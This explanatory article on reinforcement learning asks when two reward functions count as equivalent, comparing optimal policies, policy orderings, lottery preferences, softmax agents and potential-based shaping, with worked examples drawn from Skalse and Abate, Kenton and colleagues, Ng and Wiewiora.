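Whether two rewards count as the same depends on what we want to conclude from their agreement. Skalse and Abate point out that someone who only wants to imitate an agent can use an inferred reward that differs from the agent's real preferences, as long as it helps with the imitation. The same reward can mislead someone who wants to understand the agent's motives and so needs a reward that matches those preferences.

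### Five inferences

Skalse and colleagues give a general test for such conclusions. Suppose two rewards share one property, such as their optimal policies, and we want to infer that they also share another, such as the choices an agent makes in a new environment. The inference is safe if every pair of rewards that shares the first property also shares the second. The table shows this test applied to five common inferences.

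| Inference | Agreement that supports it | What can go wrong with less |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that is optimal under R₂ is also optimal under R₁ in this environment | same optimal policies in this environment | if the two sets of optimal policies only overlap, training on R₂ could produce a policy that is bad under R₁ |
| An imperfect policy that beats another under R₂ also beats it under R₁ in this environment | same policy ordering in this environment | rewards with the same optimal policies can rank the other policies differently |
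| R₁ and R₂ still have the same optimal choices after the dynamics change | same optimal policies under all dynamics, at the present discount factor | the agreement may depend on the old transition probabilities |
| R₁ and R₂ still have the same optimal choices after the discount factor changes | same optimal policies at both discount factors, which a positive affine transformation guarantees | potential shaping for one discount factor can change the optimal policies at another |
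| Agents with R₁ and R₂ want the same thing | same ranking of all lotteries over trajectories from each state | agents with clearly different aims can count as equivalent |

The third row calls for agreement under all dynamics when we don't know what the new dynamics will be. If we do know them, agreement under those dynamics is enough. To compare imperfect policies after the change, we would need the same policy ordering under the new dynamics.

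The first four rows follow from definitions and proofs. The fifth needs an argument, because "want the same thing" has no accepted formal definition.

### Would the agents still agree if things were different?

The case for using optimal policies is that if two perfect agents have the same optimal choices in every state, watching them in that environment could never show that their objectives differ. This fits the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) summarises as the view that we can usefully understand an agent's behaviour as trying to optimise an objective.

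The best objection is that two rewards with the same favourite option may rank the other options differently, so agents can choose differently when the favourite is removed. In the example, if we remove *via*, an agent with the base reward takes *direct*, but one whose reward for *direct* is only 0.5 takes *slip*.

The reward of 0 for optimal actions and −1 for all others is an even clearer case. It favours a fixed list of actions, so an agent with this reward would still take via if via led to End and earned nothing. Kenton and colleagues similarly criticise definitions of agency based only on what a system actually does. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is "optimal" for stopping the water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

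The policy ordering ranks every policy, so it still determines the best choice when some policies are unavailable. Because the ranking includes randomised policies, it also determines how much better one policy is than another, up to a choice of unit. It covers every trade-off that someone who will only act in one environment could face.

However, two rewards may order policies the same way only because of the particular dynamics. The reward that gives 9 when slip lands in End and −10 when it lands in Middle orders policies like the base reward because the two outcomes are equally likely. If slip could be made to always land in End, an agent with the base reward would gain nothing from the change, because slip would then be worth 0 and via is worth 3. An agent with the other reward would give up as much as 6 units of return for the change, because slip would then be worth 9.

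A more extreme example is two prisoners in a locked room. One wants to leave and the other wants to stay, but nothing either of them does affects where they will be. If each prisoner's reward depends only on location, all policies have equal value under each reward. The two rewards therefore have the same policy ordering, but it would be strange to conclude that the prisoners want the same thing.

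These objections suggest that an objective is whatever stays fixed when the consequences of actions change. Kenton and colleagues similarly define an agent as, roughly, a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares on an icy floor. It chooses left or right, moves that way with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right.

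Kenton and colleagues are defining agency, but we can extend their example to reward equivalence by adding two more mice. One wants only to be in the right-hand square, and the other wants only to move right.

| Environment | Wants cheese | Wants the right-hand square | Wants to move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | right | right | right |
| ice reverses 75% of moves | left | left | right |
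| cheese is on the left with probability 0.9 | left | right | right |

In the original environment, the three mice have the same optimal policy. They also have the same policy ordering, because each mouse makes only one choice, between two actions, and does better the more often it chooses right. Telling all three apart requires both changes.

The mice must know about the changes. If someone moves the cheese secretly, the first mouse still goes right, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether it wants cheese. Kenton and colleagues note that most policies learned by reinforcement learning are fixed after training, so they don't adapt when the effects of their actions change. Only retraining would produce a different policy, so the researchers treat the training process as the agent. The predictions in the table's third and fourth rows likewise assume that the agent plans or trains again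 after the change.

### Can anyone check agreement under all dynamics?

Nobody can observe an agent under every possible set of dynamics. Skalse and Abate say this makes stronger notions of equivalence redundant for their purposes, since the learning methods they study can't even guarantee that an inferred reward transfers to one altered environment. This is a good reason not to promise agreement under all dynamics when learning a reward. It is a weaker objection to defining equivalence that way, because two rewards can express the same objective even if nobody can prove it.

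If two agents act optimally and understand their environment, a difference between their optimal choices in one environment shows that their objectives differ, but matching choices in any finite number of environments don't rule out a difference in the next one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if neither of two sources of data determines the other, combining them always leaves less ambiguity about the reward than either source alone. They add that most sources have similar ambiguities within a single environment, so varying the environment helps more than combining sources from the same one.

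We must also choose what the rewards should agree on under all dynamics. If they only have to agree on optimal policies, two agents can agree that one action is always best and disagree about all the others. Two agents that order policies the same way under all dynamics can still prefer different environments. Requiring agreement on lotteries over trajectories excludes both cases, so this criterion appears in the table's last row.

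An agent's patience, represented by its discount factor, could be part of its objective or a separate trait. If it is part of the objective, each agent should rank trajectories using its own discount factor, and two agents with the same reward but different patience may want different things. If it is a separate trait, two rewards that express one objective should still agree when both agents become more patient. Positive affine transformations always pass this test, but potential shaping can fail it. Both views seem defensible, but anyone claiming that two agents share an objective should specify which view they are using.

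Agents that want the same thing in this sense won't necessarily cooperate. Suppose each of two robots receives a reward of 1 whenever it holds the only battery. Their reward functions are identical, but each robot's reward depends on whether that robot holds the battery, so they compete.

### How far the comparison with utility theory goes

Agreement on lotteries has a precedent in expected utility theory, which ranks uncertain options by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences between all lotteries determine the utilities up to a positive affine transformation.

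The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates why a ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine the best choice. Someone must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If the utilities are 10 for staying dry without an umbrella, 5 for carrying one and 0 for getting wet, taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes are ranked the same way, but leaving the umbrella is now better, with an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it.

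The article then uses the idea from measurement theory that the changes we allow to a scale determine which of its features are meaningful. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness records only which minerals can scratch which, so any change that keeps the order is allowed. Length in inches allows only multiplication by a positive constant, so ratios of lengths are meaningful. Utility allows positive affine transformations, so ratios of differences are meaningful.

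This idea also explains the choice between our notions of equivalence. If we require only the same optimal policies, the only meaningful fact about an action's gap is whether it is zero. If we require the same policy ordering, the ratios between gaps are meaningful, but how slip's expected reward divides between its two outcomes is not. That division becomes meaningful if we require agreement on lotteries over trajectories.

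For rewards, the affine transformation applies to the return of a trajectory, not to the individual rewards, so it permits potential shaping as well as scaling. But Skalse and Abate point out that the comparison with utility theory is limited, because a policy produces a lottery over trajectories, but not every lottery comes from a policy in a given environment.

In the example, if we ignore the choice of action in Middle and End, there are four trajectories, with returns of 3 for via, 2 for direct, 0 for slipping into End and 2 for slipping into Middle. Once we fix the unit and the zero point, two numbers remain to be determined. An agent's preferences between policies determine one of them, the position of direct between slip and via. They don't determine the other, the difference in return between slip's two outcomes, because no policy can make one outcome more likely than the other.

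Starting states create a similar problem. A complete set of preferences would cover lotteries between trajectories that start in different states, although no policy can choose where the agent starts. Skalse and colleagues show that two rewards agree on these lotteries too only if any shaping between them uses a potential with the same value in every possible starting state. The condition in the table is weaker because it compares only trajectories that start in the same state.

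We could ask a person to compare lotteries that no policy can produce, just as economists ask people about hypothetical gambles. The von Neumann–Morgenstern criterion is therefore easier to apply to someone who can answer questions than to an agent we can only watch.

### Agents that choose by softmax

So far we have assumed that agents choose optimally or rank policies by expected return. An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can behave differently under two rewards that agree on every lottery. One example is the Boltzmann-rational agent described earlier, whose rule for turning action values into probabilities is known as softmax. With β = 1, its choices in Start are:

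| Action | Base reward | Base reward doubled |
|---|---|---|
| via | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| direct | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| slip | 0.090 | 0.016 |

Doubling the reward keeps the same policy ordering under any dynamics and discount factor, but it also doubles the gaps in value between actions, so a Boltzmann-rational agent makes fewer mistakes. This fits Theorems 45 and 46 in Skalse and Abate's 2024 article, under which only potential shaping and successor redistribution, not positive scaling, preserve the behaviour of Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised agents.

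Some mistakes don't depend on the reward's scale. Suppose an agent takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three actions at random. It takes *via* about 93% of the time under the base reward, the doubled reward and the version that lowers *direct* to 0.5. For this agent, two rewards with the same optimal policies are interchangeable.

Skalse and Abate prove that if an agent's policy changes continuously with the reward and stays the same when the reward is multiplied by any positive constant, the agent must follow the same policy for every reward. Multiplying a reward by smaller and smaller positive constants brings it towards zero without changing the policy, so by continuity the policy must be the one the agent follows under the zero reward. Optimal agents avoid this result because their behaviour jumps when two actions tie.

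Doubling the reward can even change which action an entropy-regularised agent takes most often. Suppose action A earns 0.3 and leads to a state where one action earns 0 and the other two earn −100. Action B earns 0 and leads to a state where all three actions earn 0. A third action in the first state is much worse, and nothing else earns reward. A is optimal for reward alone, but after B the agent can collect a larger bonus for acting randomly. If γ is 0.5 and the bonus has weight 1, the extra bonus is worth 0.5 × ln 3 ≈ 0.55, so the agent takes B more often than A. If we double the reward, A's advantage in reward grows to 0.6, which exceeds 0.55, so the agent takes A more often.

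Doubling an agent's reward doesn't seem to change its objective. The LessWrong entry *utility function* describes utility as a measure of how strongly an agent pursues one thing relative to others, and doubling every reward leaves these comparisons the same. We also can't tell from a Boltzmann-rational agent's choices whether it has a larger reward or a larger β, because the choices depend only on the product of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with comparing people: if utility measures only each person's preferences, we can't assume that 10 units for Alice equal 10 for Bob. An equivalence between rewards can therefore show that two agents want the same thing, but not that they want it equally strongly.

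Mistakes can also give information about a reward that optimal choices don't. Two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational behaviour in an environment, at the same β, exactly when their difference is a trivial reward in that environment. If this is true under all dynamics, the difference must be potential shaping, by the argument we used for changes that are safe for every reward. If β may differ between agents but stays fixed for each, the rewards may also differ by positive scaling. Observing two such agents under all dynamics would therefore be enough to tell whether they rank all lotteries over trajectories the same way.

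For instance, the two agents that prefer different environments would show this difference in their behaviour if they also had a second action in s₁ that leads to s₂ and earns nothing. At β = 1, the first agent takes a₁ 75% of the time if a₁ keeps it in s₁, and 62% if a₁ leads to s₂. The second agent takes a₁ 64% and 73% of the time, respectively. This partly answers the objection that behaviour could never reveal enough to establish agreement on lotteries, but only for agents whose mistakes follow the softmax rule with a constant β.

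### Equivalent rewards can be easier or harder to learn from

All the comparisons so far assume that agents already know the values of their actions. A learning algorithm has to discover these values, and potential shaping can help or hinder it without changing any ranking of policies.

In the 1999 gridworld experiments, Ng and colleagues compared learning without shaping to learning with the distance-based potential described earlier and with a potential half that size. The start and goal were in opposite corners, and rewards were not discounted.

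In a second experiment, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was an estimate of how much of the task remained, so an agent with two flags counted as halfway through. Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned estimate. They report that potentials based on subgoals speed up learning too, so a rough estimate of progress can be enough to help.

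The ideal potential is the optimal value function. With it, each action's expected reward equals minus its gap, so an agent can act optimally by considering only immediate rewards. In the example, the action via then earns 0, direct earns −1 and slip earns −2 on average. Leaving Middle also earns 0.

Suppose an agent learns by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of each action's value. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the action taken towards the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. All estimates start at 0, and the agent always takes the action with the highest one. Under the base reward, if the agent tries direct first, the estimate for direct rises above 0 and the agent never tries anything else. Under the shaped reward, the estimates for direct and slip fall below 0 as soon as the agent tries them, while the estimate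 for via stays at 0, so the agent settles on via.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that we can get exactly the same effect without changing the reward. We simply add Φ(s) to the initial estimate of every action in state s. Write Q for the estimates of the learner that receives the shaping. The amount by which it corrects an estimate is proportional to

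r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a).

For the learner with different starting estimates, the correction is proportional to

r + γ·max [Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)],

which is the same number. Given the same experiences, the two learners therefore make identical corrections, and their estimates for the actions in a state always differ by the same constant, Φ(s). This constant doesn't affect which action has the highest estimate, nor does it affect softmax probabilities. Both learners therefore have the same chance of choosing each action next.

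A badly chosen potential has the same effect as starting with bad estimates. If we give Middle a potential of −20 and the other states 0, via earns −10 and leaving Middle earns 26. A learner that tries via first lowers its estimate of via below 0 and never takes it again. Under the base reward, the estimate would stay at 0, so the learner could try via again and discover its true value. The two rewards rank every lottery over trajectories from each state the same way, but the shaped one can prevent this learner from finding the best policy.

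Wiewiora notes that in tasks where an agent must find a goal, initial estimates that are too low can make learning time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Estimates that are too high encourage the agent to explore, and in deterministic environments they keep the time to find the goal polynomial. When the states are discrete, he recommends setting the initial estimates directly instead of adding shaping rewards. He leaves open how much shaping helps when the states are continuous and the learner can represent them only approximately.
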